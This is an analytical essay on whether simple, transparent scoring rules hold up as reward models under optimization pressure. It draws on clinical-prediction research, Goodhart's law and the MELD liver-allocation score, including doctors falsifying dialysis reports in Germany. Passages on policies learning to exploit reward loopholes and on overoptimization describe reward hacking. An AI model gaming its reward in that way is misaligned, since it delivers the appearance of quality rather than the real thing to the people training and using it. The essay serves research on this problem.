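# Can simple, transparent scoring rules stay valid as reward models under optimization pressure?

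## Why simple scoring rules predict well, and what changes when a score becomes a target

A scoring rule is a fixed formula or checklist that turns a few named features of a case into one number. Doctors use one called CURB-65 to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is. The patient gets one point each for new confusion, high blood urea, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older, and the guideline recommends hospital care at three points or more. Similar rules exist for parole, lending and university admissions. Researchers have compared such rules with expert judgment for about a century, and the experts have mostly done worse.

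Developers of AI systems also use simple scoring rules to train models. After a large language model has learned to produce text, its developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and using an algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*. Whatever assigns the score is the *reward model*, which is often a large neural network whose workings nobody can read. A *compact* reward model has few parts. It may be a formula, a short checklist, or a small learned model over named features, and much of its appeal is that a person can hope to inspect it.

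However, the evidence for simple rules is about prediction. The classic studies mostly scored students, patients and parolees using features already on file, which nobody was trying to change. Training, in contrast, is meant to raise the score. How accurate a rule remains under training depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how long an agent or a training process searches for ways to raise the score.

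### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people paroled from the state's prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime, the sentence and the parolee's age, and counted how many favored success on parole, giving each fact equal weight. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest empirical comparison of the two methods that they know of. Two psychiatrists' forecasts of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. Their forecasts of failure were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown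 number of doubtful cases, which the count could not do.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected this and similar comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). There were 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the passages that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later rejected the exception too, because its statistics were inflated.

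One of these studies compared a clerk using a two-variable equation with university counselors in predicting the first-term grades of 162 freshmen. The clerk had each student's high school rank and aptitude score. The counselors had the same information plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with grades among the men and .70 among the women, compared with .35 and .69 for the counselors' predictions. Meehl scored this as a tie, while Grove and Meehl counted the gap among the men as significant. On either reading, the interview gave the counselors no advantage over the clerk.

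Meehl noted limits to this evidence. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Little was known about how good the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their equations on the same people they used to fit them. On the other hand, only seven of the fifteen studies with several variables had used efficient statistical weights. The other eight had used weights chosen by judgment or something cruder.

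*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the larger count, covered 136 studies and found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. The studies covered many fields, including diagnosis, treatment, job performance, parole and bankruptcy, and in most of them the clinician had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was clearly better in 8, where "clearly" meant a gap roughly the size of 60 percent correct against 50. The eight exceptions had no field or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information, which is plausible, though they could also be a small minority of real exceptions.

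The evidence from diagnostic medicine is harder to dismiss. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots in the lung, strep throat and ankle fractures. For each of 46 comparisons, they recorded how many patients each method cleared of the disease and how many of those cleared actually had it. The share of missed disease was similar in 36 comparisons, and in nine of these the rule cleared more people, which is a real gain. The rule missed more disease in eight comparisons. In the other two it missed less but raised more false alarms, so no rule both missed less disease and cleared more people.

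Much of the difference between the rules and the doctors seems to come from the thresholds they use. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected lung clot, a very cautious rule caught 96 percent of the clots but correctly cleared only 25 percent of the patients without one, while doctors caught 71 percent and cleared 69 percent. In another study, of 7,940 patients, the widely used Wells score caught 68 percent and correctly cleared 72 percent, and doctors caught 69 percent and cleared 70 percent. Some researchers may have known the diagnosis when they applied the rule, which would bias the comparison in the rule's favour. But in 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had first filled in structured data that could include the items the rule adds up, which probably favours the doctors.

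### Why the weights hardly matter

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* why the crude weights in Meehl's collection were not a handicap. Dawes called a linear model proper if its feature weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper if the weights are chosen some other way. The simplest improper model uses unit weights. It converts the features to a common scale, reverses the sign of any that predict a lower outcome, and adds them up.

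The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome in comparisons that Dawes reports. The random weights had the right signs but random sizes, and were drawn 10,000 times. The last column shows how well fitted weights predicted cases that were not used to fit them.

| Prediction | Cases and features | Judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
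| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 90 students, 10 features | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 90 students, 10 features | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 features | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights beat the average judge in every row. The .19 in the last row is somewhat doubtful, since the admissions committee had changed its scale and only 23 students had usable data. Unit weights beat fitted ones everywhere except in the psychiatric data.

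Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose there are k features on a common scale, each correlating r with the outcome and ρ with every other feature. Their plain sum then correlates with the outcome at

R = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

Five features with r = .3 and ρ = .2 give R = .5, well above the .3 that each achieves alone, because their separate errors partly cancel. Unit weights are optimal in this symmetrical case. Real features are less alike, so their best weights differ, but weighting them equally loses little accuracy. Dawes illustrates this with the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and .93 when X and Y correlate .5. Overlap among the features lowers accuracy somewhat, as the formula shows, but also makes the choice of weights matter less.

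Sampling error explains the rest. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, and Dawes estimates that it takes 15 to 20 cases per feature for them to match simple weights. The psychiatric study had about 78 patients per feature, and fitted weights predicted better there. The Illinois study had nine students per feature, which is below Dawes's range.

All this assumes that someone has picked the right features. Dawes thinks experts are good at picking features but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

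Dawes also reports one apparent failure of linear models. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and the officers (74 percent correct) narrowly beat linear models built to imitate them (72 percent). Lewis Goldberg then rescaled the badly skewed financial ratios and reversed the result for most of the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 80 percent of the firms.

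The result depends on three conditions. First, the features must be on a common scale. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums did somewhat worse than fitted weights across their 136 studies, but the sums they mention were of raw scores, which Dawes would have called nonsensical for features measured in different units. Second, more of each feature must mean a better outcome, whatever the values of the other features. Third, the features must not have strong negative correlations with each other. If X and Y correlate −.5, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only .50. Dawes notes that selection produces such correlations among graduate students, because applicants with weak test scores get in only with strong grades.

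More important for a reward, the choice of weights makes little difference only while people don't change their features to raise their scores. Suppose an applicant can add one unit to X or to Y with the same effort. Under X + 2Y the applicant will work only on Y, and under 2X + Y only on X, even though the two scores rank people similarly when no one is trying to raise their score. Under unit weights, the applicant will work on whichever feature has the lowest *manipulation cost*, the effort needed to change a feature without changing the quality it stands for. Because the points add up, a few easy items can also make up for missing an important one. This *compensation* is harmless in a population where the easy items and the important ones naturally rise together.

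### Checklists from a language model

Dawes measured success by correlation, but medicine and lending mostly use two other measures. *Discrimination* is the chance that a score ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. It is reported as the c-statistic, or AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risk matches the observed rate. If a score predicts a 10 percent risk of death for a group of patients and 20 percent of them die, it is poorly calibrated, even if it ranks every patient correctly. A correct ranking is enough to decide who gets the last free bed, but deciding whether a patient needs a bed at all also requires an accurate estimate of risk.

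The old finding holds up in current hospital data by the first yardstick. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that builds unit-weighted medical checklists. A language model reads a description of the data and some summary statistics, but no patient records. It then proposes yes-or-no rules in a restricted format that allows thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short combinations. Ordinary code tests each rule on the data and discards those that discriminate too poorly or flag nearly the same patients as a rule already in the pool. A second language-model agent removes rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist from the rest. Code then sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

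One resulting checklist uses four items to predict death among people with cystic fibrosis. Three concern FEV1, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected in a healthy person: a fall of at least 15 percent from the five-year best, a current value of 50 percent or less, and a current value of 30 percent or less. The fourth is a long course of intravenous antibiotics. Each item carries one point, and two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30 percent meets both of the current-value thresholds and so scores two points, which means the choice of items still gives a very low FEV1 more weight.

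Across eight prediction tasks from two large hospital databases, AgentScore's checklists had a mean c-statistic of 0.71. Logistic regression, which fits a weight for each feature, reached 0.72, and decision trees reached 0.73. Two methods that learn small whole-number weights reached 0.66 and 0.68. An earlier method for unit-weighted checklists averaged 0.62, although it beat AgentScore on three of the eight tasks. Results ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 across tasks. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also tested checklists on patients from outside the institution or country that supplied the training data. The checklists discriminated better in these patients than established intensive-care scores and the usual criteria for lung-transplant referral.

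The language model alone does not account for this result. When the researchers let it write checklists without testing the rules against data, the mean fell to 0.59. The full method divides the work as Dawes recommended, with the language model in the expert's role, suggesting what to look at, and a mechanical procedure deciding what to keep. The checklists were compared with fairly simple models, so the figures do not show how much a large network would gain on the same patients. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues offer the checklists as research products, with no guarantee that they hold up when the patient population changes. The checklists also did not exist when the data were collected, so no patient or doctor had a reason to aim at them.

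### Simple, transparent, public

People who favour such rules often praise them as simple and transparent, but these are different properties. A rule is *simple* if it has few parts and *transparent* if a person can read it and see why a case got its score. A third property is *publicity*, which means that the party being scored knows the rule. A small neural network is fairly simple but opaque. A published schedule of several thousand point values is transparent and public but not simple. A five-item checklist that a lender keeps secret is simple, and transparent to the lender, but not public. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues add that a model a doctor can understand may still be useless at the bedside if it needs a calculator.

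These properties have different effects once someone tries to raise the score. A rule with few parts measures few aspects of quality, so there are more ways to gain points while neglecting the rest. Transparency mainly helps the rule's owner, who can see which item has gone wrong and replace it. Publicity helps the party being scored, who can aim for whatever earns points. Secrecy probably protects less in language model training than it does among people, because the policy can learn to exploit a loophole without ever seeing the rule. The policy produces thousands of answers, the rule scores each one, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever went with high scores.

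### How a valid score goes bad

A score can lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to raise it. Treatments improve, the economy changes, or the mix of patients shifts, and the old relation between features and outcome no longer holds. This is *drift*. *Gaming* is when someone raises the score without the matching change in what it is meant to measure. When a score decides who receives the next donated liver, for example, the doctors of every patient on the list have a reason to pay attention to its inputs. Drift and gaming can produce the same decline in accuracy, but they need different fixes. Refitting the rule to recent data is the natural fix for drift, whereas people gaming the score may respond by shifting their effort to another feature.

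A score can also work less well than expected through *selection on its errors*, even when the world hasn't changed and no one acts in bad faith. Every measure has some error, so picking the top scorers means picking partly for quality and partly for luck in the measurement. Stricter selection brings in more of that luck.

The usual name for the deterioration of targets is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a pattern in the statistics is apt to break down once someone leans on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, adding that the pressure also corrupts the process the indicator is there to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

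- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy selects for its noise as well as for the goal.
- Extremal: selection pushes cases into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the party using the proxy intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the link to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy.

The *regressional* kind is another name for selection on errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable for any inexact measure. A reward that favours long answers can show the causal kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case a policy that learns to write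 longer answers gains reward without improving quality. Most of what people call gaming is adversarial, though the agent may use any of the other mechanisms to achieve its goal. The scheme does not cover drift, because drift happens without anyone optimizing.

The extremal variant is particularly relevant to simple rules, because Manheim and Garrabrant name a preference for simpler measures as one of its causes. A relation that is nearly linear among ordinary cases may curve outside them, and a rule fitted to ordinary cases will miss the curve. Dawes's robustness result depends on each feature keeping the same direction of relationship with the outcome throughout its range. The result isn't assured to hold in regions the data didn't cover, and a hard enough search for high scores is likely to reach those regions.

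### Equal and unequal gaming

A small calculation shows which kinds of gaming do damage. Let q be the true quality of a case, and let the observed score be x = q + m, where m is the points gained by gaming. Assume m is independent of q, so its distribution is the same for good and bad cases.

Suppose first that everyone games the score by the same amount, say ten points. The ranking stays the same, so discrimination doesn't suffer. But calibration gets worse, so a pass mark set before the gaming now admits people it would have kept out, until someone raises it by ten points.

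Now let the amount of gaming differ from case to case. The slope of q on x, which is the expected gain in quality for each extra point of score, is

slope = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(m)),

and the correlation between quality and score is the square root of the slope. Without gaming both are 1. If m varies as much as q does, the slope falls to 0.5 and the correlation to about 0.71. A case that stands ten points above another is now, on average, only five points better. If q and m both follow the normal bell curve, the score puts a random pair of cases in the right order three times out of four, where it used to do so every time. The top 1 percent by score, who would have averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in quality, average 1.9.

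Variation in gaming therefore does far more harm than the amount of gaming. An owner who discovers the problem can restore calibration by halving the predicted differences, but no rescaling recovers the lost ranking, because the score does not record which points were honest. The same holds among the answers that a policy gives to one question. A trick that adds the same bonus to every answer does not change which answers training favors, whereas a trick that only some answers use shifts training toward those answers.

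The harm from gaming depends on who can game the score easily, as well as on how many do. Assuming that quality (q) and gaming (m) are independent is therefore generous. If their variances are equal and weaker cases game more, with a correlation of −.5 between q and m, the correlation between score and quality drops from .71 under independence to .50. If better cases game more, with a correlation of +.5, the correlation between score and quality is .87, and gaming does comparatively little harm.

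Assuming normal errors is also optimistic, because quality then keeps rising with the score, though more slowly, however far out one selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap, and pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal (their "weak" Goodhart's law) or harms it (the "strong" one). The harmful case corresponds to what researchers who train language models call *overoptimization*, the stage at which the reward still rises while real quality falls.

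A checklist has some protection here, because nobody can score more points than it has items. But this limit also creates an exception to the rule about equal gaming, because the score can no longer rank cases once they all have full marks.

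## The MELD score in liver transplantation

Since March 1, 2002, a formula called the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, has largely set the order in which Americans waiting for a donated liver receive offers. It combines three blood tests into a number from 6 to 40, and a higher number means a higher risk of dying within three months without a transplant. Before 2002, the order depended partly on doctors' judgment. At that time, surgeons in the United States transplanted a little over 5,000 livers a year, and more than 2,000 people a year died waiting. The doctors who supply the inputs want the organ for their own patients, and their hospitals gain or lose a transplant depending on the order.

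### Priority for patients in intensive care

*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) describes the allocation rules used before MELD. A donated liver went first to the transplant centers in its own area, and about three quarters of livers stayed there. Within the area, patients in intensive care came ahead of everyone else, no matter how sick the others were. A coarse severity grade and time on the waiting list determined the rest of the order. Many patients had the same grade, so waiting time often decided who came first, although earlier research had found that it predicted health poorly.

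Doctors could influence all of these inputs. A center could list patients years before they needed a liver. The severity grade depended partly on ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, which doctors can measure objectively only by invasive surgery. Snyder mentions a widespread belief that most centers gave nearly everyone a high mark for it, but no data confirm this. A center could also send a patient to the front of the line by moving them to an intensive-care bed. In the best-known case, the Chicago Tribune reported that some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when word came of a suitable liver. Medicare later fined the university $2 million.

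The 2002 reform abruptly removed the reward for intensive care, so Snyder could see how much of the use of intensive care had depended on the reward. The study compares the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. Snyder also calculated each patient's MELD score from the blood tests on file, estimating the score where a test was missing.

| | Year before | Year after |
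|---|---|---|
| Transplant patients coming from intensive care | 24.4% | 13.4% |
| – in areas with one center | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| – in areas with several centers | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of intensive-care patients, one center | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of intensive-care patients, several centers | 26.0 | 31.3 |
| Average MELD of all transplant patients | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The share of liver recipients who came from intensive care fell by almost half, even though recipients were sicker on average. It fell by 12.7 percentage points in areas where centers competed and by 3.4 points in areas with only one center. Each additional center in an area was associated with a further drop of about 3.6 points, and this estimate stayed between 3.3 and 4.8 when Snyder controlled for local trends, the scarcity of livers and other differences. Before the reform, intensive-care patients in competitive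 areas had also been about three MELD points healthier than those elsewhere. That gap disappeared afterwards, although this result is weaker and loses statistical significance under some of the controls.

The rise in the average score from 18.3 to 20.0 calls for some caution. By the second year, transplant centers selected patients by MELD, which raises the average MELD of those chosen whether or not the score is accurate. The fall in intensive care use does not depend on the score, though, and is hard to explain without gaming. Snyder does not claim that competition caused the gaming, because areas with many transplant centers may differ from others in ways the study could not control for.

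The gaming did not visibly change who received livers. If competing centers had been pushing healthier patients past sicker ones, ending the practice should have raised the average MELD score at transplant most in the competitive areas. Snyder found practically no such difference. At the upper limit of the main estimate, each additional center was associated with a rise of 0.66 points, which Snyder equates to about 0.3 percent in expected one-year survival. Each center probably moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the moves largely cancelled out. This is close to the case of equal gaming, in which the ranking is preserved, and it mainly wasted intensive-care beds. Because the test compares areas with each other, it would not detect a distortion they all shared, such as listing patients early.

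### Three blood tests

Doctors first used MELD in 2000, to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. The first version also took account of the cause of the disease, but the version for allocating livers kept only the blood tests. De Ferrante, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2024), in *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*, give the formula as

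MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43.

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears. Both are measured in milligrams per deciliter. The INR measures how slowly the blood clots, which matters because the liver makes most clotting proteins. The formula treats any value below 1 as 1, and any creatinine above 4.0 as 4.0. Because it uses the logarithm of each value, doubling creatinine from 1 to 2 adds the same 6.6 points as doubling it from 2 to 4.

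Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a test taken afterwards would make the kidneys look healthier than they are. If a patient has had dialysis twice in the past week, the MELD formula therefore sets creatinine to 4.0 regardless of the test result.

A patient with a creatinine of 1.0, a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.8 has a MELD score of about 17. Creatinine adds nothing, bilirubin adds 4.2 points, the INR adds 6.6, and the rest is the formula's constant. If the patient's center falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the formula sets creatinine to 4.0, which adds 13.3 points and raises the score to about 30. To gain as much from bilirubin, the center would have to report a value of 100 instead of 3. The higher score gives the patient much higher priority. In the European data that de Ferrante and colleagues analyzed, patients with a score of 20 had about a 10 percent risk of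 dying within 90 days, and patients with a score of 30 had a risk of more than 50 percent.

Despite this loophole, MELD seems to have worked better than what came before it. *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results* (Moraes, Oliveira and Fonseca-Neto, 2017) reviewed eight studies, all of which found fewer deaths on the waiting list under MELD. *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models* reports that deaths on the German waiting list fell from about 20 percent to 10 percent after MELD was introduced. Comparisons over time like the German one can't separate the effect of the score from other improvements in care.

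### False dialysis reports in Germany

German hospitals send their patients' results to Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands that allocates organs for eight countries. Eurotransplant offers livers to patients in order of their MELD scores, except in emergencies and when patients need several organs at once. In 2012 it emerged that doctors at some German centers had been falsifying the data.

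The best-documented cases come from the university hospital in Göttingen, because they reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Its ruling, BGH (2017), describes six patients who received livers there in 2010 and 2011. For each of them, the surgeon on trial had arranged for Eurotransplant to receive a report of two dialysis sessions that never took place. The patients then moved up the list, as in the calculation above. All six urgently needed a liver, and the trial court found that the surgeon had acted to help them, with no sign of improper payment.

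A commission of the German Medical Association, the hospitals and the health insurers examined all 24 German liver transplant programs for 2010 and 2011. *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by the German ethics reference center DRZE, reports that the commission found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatement at four of them: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one of the Munich hospitals. Some of the false entries concerned dialysis and others laboratory results. Because the gaming was uneven across programs, patients at honest centers probably lost places to patients at dishonest ones.

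A law passed in July 2012 allowed inspectors to visit transplant centers without specific suspicion. In 2013 parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to deliberately misreport a patient's health to gain priority. Public trust had suffered. In the first half of 2013, 459 people in Germany donated organs after death, compared with between 548 and 667 in the same months of earlier years. DRZE attributes the fall to the scandal.

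Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter and asked for eight years in prison. The trial court acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and the Federal Court upheld the acquittal in June 2017. To convict, a court had to find that the surgeon expected and accepted the death of someone the false reports had pushed down the list, and that this person would almost certainly have lived longer with the liver. But patients near the top of the list were usually offered other livers, and the trial court accepted that the surgeon had relied on this. The new offence could not apply to acts from 2010 and 2011.

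### Judgments and laboratory values

In both the Chicago and Göttingen cases, doctors gained priority for patients by reporting that they were in intensive care or on dialysis. MELD replaced most of these treatment reports with blood tests, but it kept the report of dialysis and gave it 13 points. Blood test results could also be falsified, since hospitals still had to report them. For another Göttingen patient, the trial court found that Eurotransplant had received a false bilirubin value, though it could not establish that the surgeon was responsible.

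The laboratory values did make gaming easier for an outsider to prove. Whether a patient needs intensive care is often a matter of opinion, so a center could defend a doubtful admission as caution, but whether a dialysis session took place is a matter of fact. Failing kidneys also raise blood values that earn no points, such as urea. According to New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*, the scale of the manipulation became clear when investigators noticed that many supposed kidney patients had normal urea levels.

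However, lying became easier. An unnecessary stay in intensive care occupies an expensive bed, whereas a false entry on a form takes almost no effort. Other inputs recorded by people, such as the diagnosis codes that affect payments to American health insurers, are also easy to falsify. The protection therefore depends on someone checking the records, and Germany introduced routine inspections only after the scandal.

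MELD's simplicity probably made cheating easier. In *Organ donations* (Müller, 2012), the heart surgeon Jan Gummert points out that liver priority depends on only a few laboratory values. A heart patient at Gummert's clinic has many laboratory tests, an ultrasound and a catheter examination, and Gummert estimates that at least five doctors would have to take part in a deception. Günter Kirste, then medical director of the German organ donation foundation, doubted that a second signature would help, because at least two people had apparently been involved in the Göttingen cheating, and wanted approval from a specialist outside transplant medicine instead.

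Centers can also influence a patient's score without falsifying laboratory results. Experts told the German trial court that differences in how laboratories measure the INR can shift a score by three to five points on average and by as many as twelve. A center that sent its blood samples to a laboratory with high readings would therefore gain points. Centers may also update a patient's score whenever they like, which gives them some choice over which day's results count. Eurotransplant limits this by making scores expire, after seven days for patients above 25, and by counting an expired score as a 6.

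Removing judgment also meant that, under the standard procedure, Eurotransplant had to offer a liver to the patient with the highest score, even if everyone involved knew that someone with a lower score needed it more urgently. Doctors still had discretion when several centers had turned a liver down. Eurotransplant then offered it to individual centers, which chose a suitable patient themselves. More than a third of German livers were allocated this way between October 2008 and October 2011, according to the BGH.

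### A disputed loss of accuracy

MELD may also have become less accurate for reasons unrelated to gaming. *The decreasing predictive power of MELD in an era of changing etiology* (2019) used data on 120,156 patients who joined the US waiting list between 2002 and 2016. MELD's c-statistic, which measures how well the score ranks patients by their risk of dying within 90 days, fell from 0.80 in 2003 to 0.70 in 2015.

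The group suggests that a change in the causes of liver disease, which would be drift, contributed to the fall. Over the period, the share of new patients with hepatitis C dropped from 33 to 17 percent, while alcohol-related and fatty liver disease became more common. MELD predicts deaths better in patients with hepatitis C (c-statistic 0.77) than in others (0.73).

But the change in hepatitis C can explain only a small part of the reported fall of 0.10. The c-statistics of the two groups differ by 0.04, so a shift of 16 percentage points from one group to the other would lower the overall c-statistic by less than 0.01. This estimate is rough, because a c-statistic also compares patients across groups and so is not an exact average over them. If the reported fall is real, the score must have become less accurate within these groups too.

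Other researchers doubt that it is real. Kwong, Mannalithara and Kim (2019) objected in *Reply to* that the original article's values were inconsistent with earlier published estimates. Kim also led the team that developed MELD 3.0, the current version of the score. The team compared it with MELDNa, an intermediate version that adds blood sodium, in US patients from 2016 to 2018. MELDNa had a c-statistic of 0.862, higher than the Baylor group reported for the original MELD in any year.

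Some of the difference comes from the scores, since MELDNa is slightly more accurate. *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality* reports c-statistics for death within 90 days of 0.912 for MELDNa and 0.896 for MELD in its validation patients. That leaves most of the gap unexplained, and a more likely cause is how the two sides count patients who receive a transplant.

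Suppose patient A has a score of 38 and receives a liver on day 5, while patient B has a score of 20 and dies on day 60. An analysis based only on who died within 90 days may count A as a survivor. This pair then counts against MELD, because the patient with the lower score died. But A might well have died within a week or two without the transplant. Kwong and colleagues used a different version of the measure, Harrell's c-statistic, which compares two patients only if both were still under observation when the first of them died. It therefore leaves this pair out.

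Godfrey, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Response to "Reply to*, accept that the conventional c-statistic has limitations, but say they chose it because the original validation of MELD had used it. Their figures are therefore calculated in the same way as the early ones, but may not mean the same thing. If the patients with the highest scores now get livers sooner, the conventional c-statistic can fall even when the blood tests predict death as well as ever. However, the same group found in *The Predictive Power of MELD is Decreasing* (Godfrey, Lai and colleagues, 2018) that the share of listed patients who received a transplant fell from 49 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2016. A lower share overall should weaken the effect, unless transplants became more concentrated among the highest scorers.

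Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of patients and dates. The same MELD score had a c-statistic of 0.896 for deaths within 90 days, 0.795 for deaths within a year and 0.691 for deaths over the whole follow-up. Among European patients with cirrhosis, de Ferrante and colleagues found values of about 0.85 to 0.86 when they predicted from the day a patient joined the list, and 0.79 to 0.81 when they predicted from later dates using the patient's latest blood tests. Predicting from later dates is closer to how Eurotransplant uses the score. A figure for MELD's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time span, the starting date and how the analysis handled transplants.

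### How transplants hide deaths

MELD changes the outcome it predicts, because patients with high scores get livers and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without them. In the data of de Ferrante and colleagues, 65 percent of patients who joined the list with a score of 36 to 40 received a transplant within 90 days, compared with 12 percent of those with a score below 15. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) shows the same pattern in the United States under MELD 3.0. By day 30, most candidates who start at 35 or above have left the list, while almost all who start below 15 are still on it.

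Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the patients who are still waiting. Suppose half of the patients with a certain medical history have received a transplant by day 30. Each similar patient still on the list then counts as two, standing in for one who has left. De Ferrante and colleagues applied this correction for transplants and for patients who left the list for other reasons. It raised the estimated risk of death within 90 days from 25 to 31 percent at a score of 25, and from 54 to 65 percent at a score of 30. Estimates without the correction therefore understate the risk of death at high scores. The correction works only to the extent that the recorded data explain why some patients got a liver and others did not.

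It had little effect on the weights of the three blood tests, and therefore on the ranking. It mainly damaged calibration, which matters because Eurotransplant uses estimated death risks to decide how many extra points to give patients whose risk MELD does not capture, such as some people with liver cancer.

A falling c-statistic can accompany better care. Mahmud and Goldberg (2019), in *Declining predictive performance of the MELD*, accept that the score's accuracy was declining but note that deaths on the waiting list were declining too. They suggest that transplant centers were using other tools to prioritize patients. False data would also lower the c-statistic, and a registry can't separate this effect from the others because a false dialysis report looks the same as a true one.

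### Revising the score

The United States adopted MELDNa in 2016 because low blood sodium is a strong sign of danger in liver disease. MELD 3.0 followed in July 2023, mainly to correct a disadvantage for women. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women on average have less of it, so a woman with failing kidneys tends to have a lower creatinine value than a man whose kidneys are equally bad. The original formula therefore gave her a lower score, as if she were healthier. This flaw was present from the start because creatinine had never measured the same thing in everyone, so it did not result from gaming or drift.

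*Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0* gives the new formula:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6.

Albumin is a protein made by the liver, and a low level is a bad sign. MELD 3.0 also caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. The tradeoff is that the score is harder to work out by hand. With the original MELD, a doctor could say how many points each test added, but in MELD 3.0 the points for creatinine depend on albumin and the points for bilirubin depend on sodium.

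The gain in accuracy was small. On the 2016 to 2018 data, the c-statistic rose from 0.862 to 0.869, and deaths in the developers' simulation of the waiting list fell from 7,850 to 7,788. The new score moved a net 8.8 percent of the patients who had died, and 14.9 percent of the women among them, into a higher priority band. Goudsmit, Putter and van Hoek (2022), in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease 3.0*, objected that the developers had published no evidence on calibration, and that moving patients between bands can look like progress even when a model estimates risk badly. The developers agreed that calibration matters and said they had checked it in preliminary work. The objection matters less for ranking patients than for decisions that rely on the estimated risk itself.

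Small gains like these are expected, given Dawes's work on weights. De Ferrante and colleagues refitted the original formula to European data, and the c-statistic of the resulting formula, DynReMELD, was only 0.004 higher. The choice of weights and caps has a much larger effect on how many points a false report can add to a patient's score. The table shows how many points a patient with a true creatinine of 1.0 would gain from a false report of dialysis under each formula.

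| Score | Creatinine value set for dialysis | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| MELD 3.0, albumin 3.5 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| MELD 3.0, albumin 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| DynReMELD | 2.5 | 8.4 |

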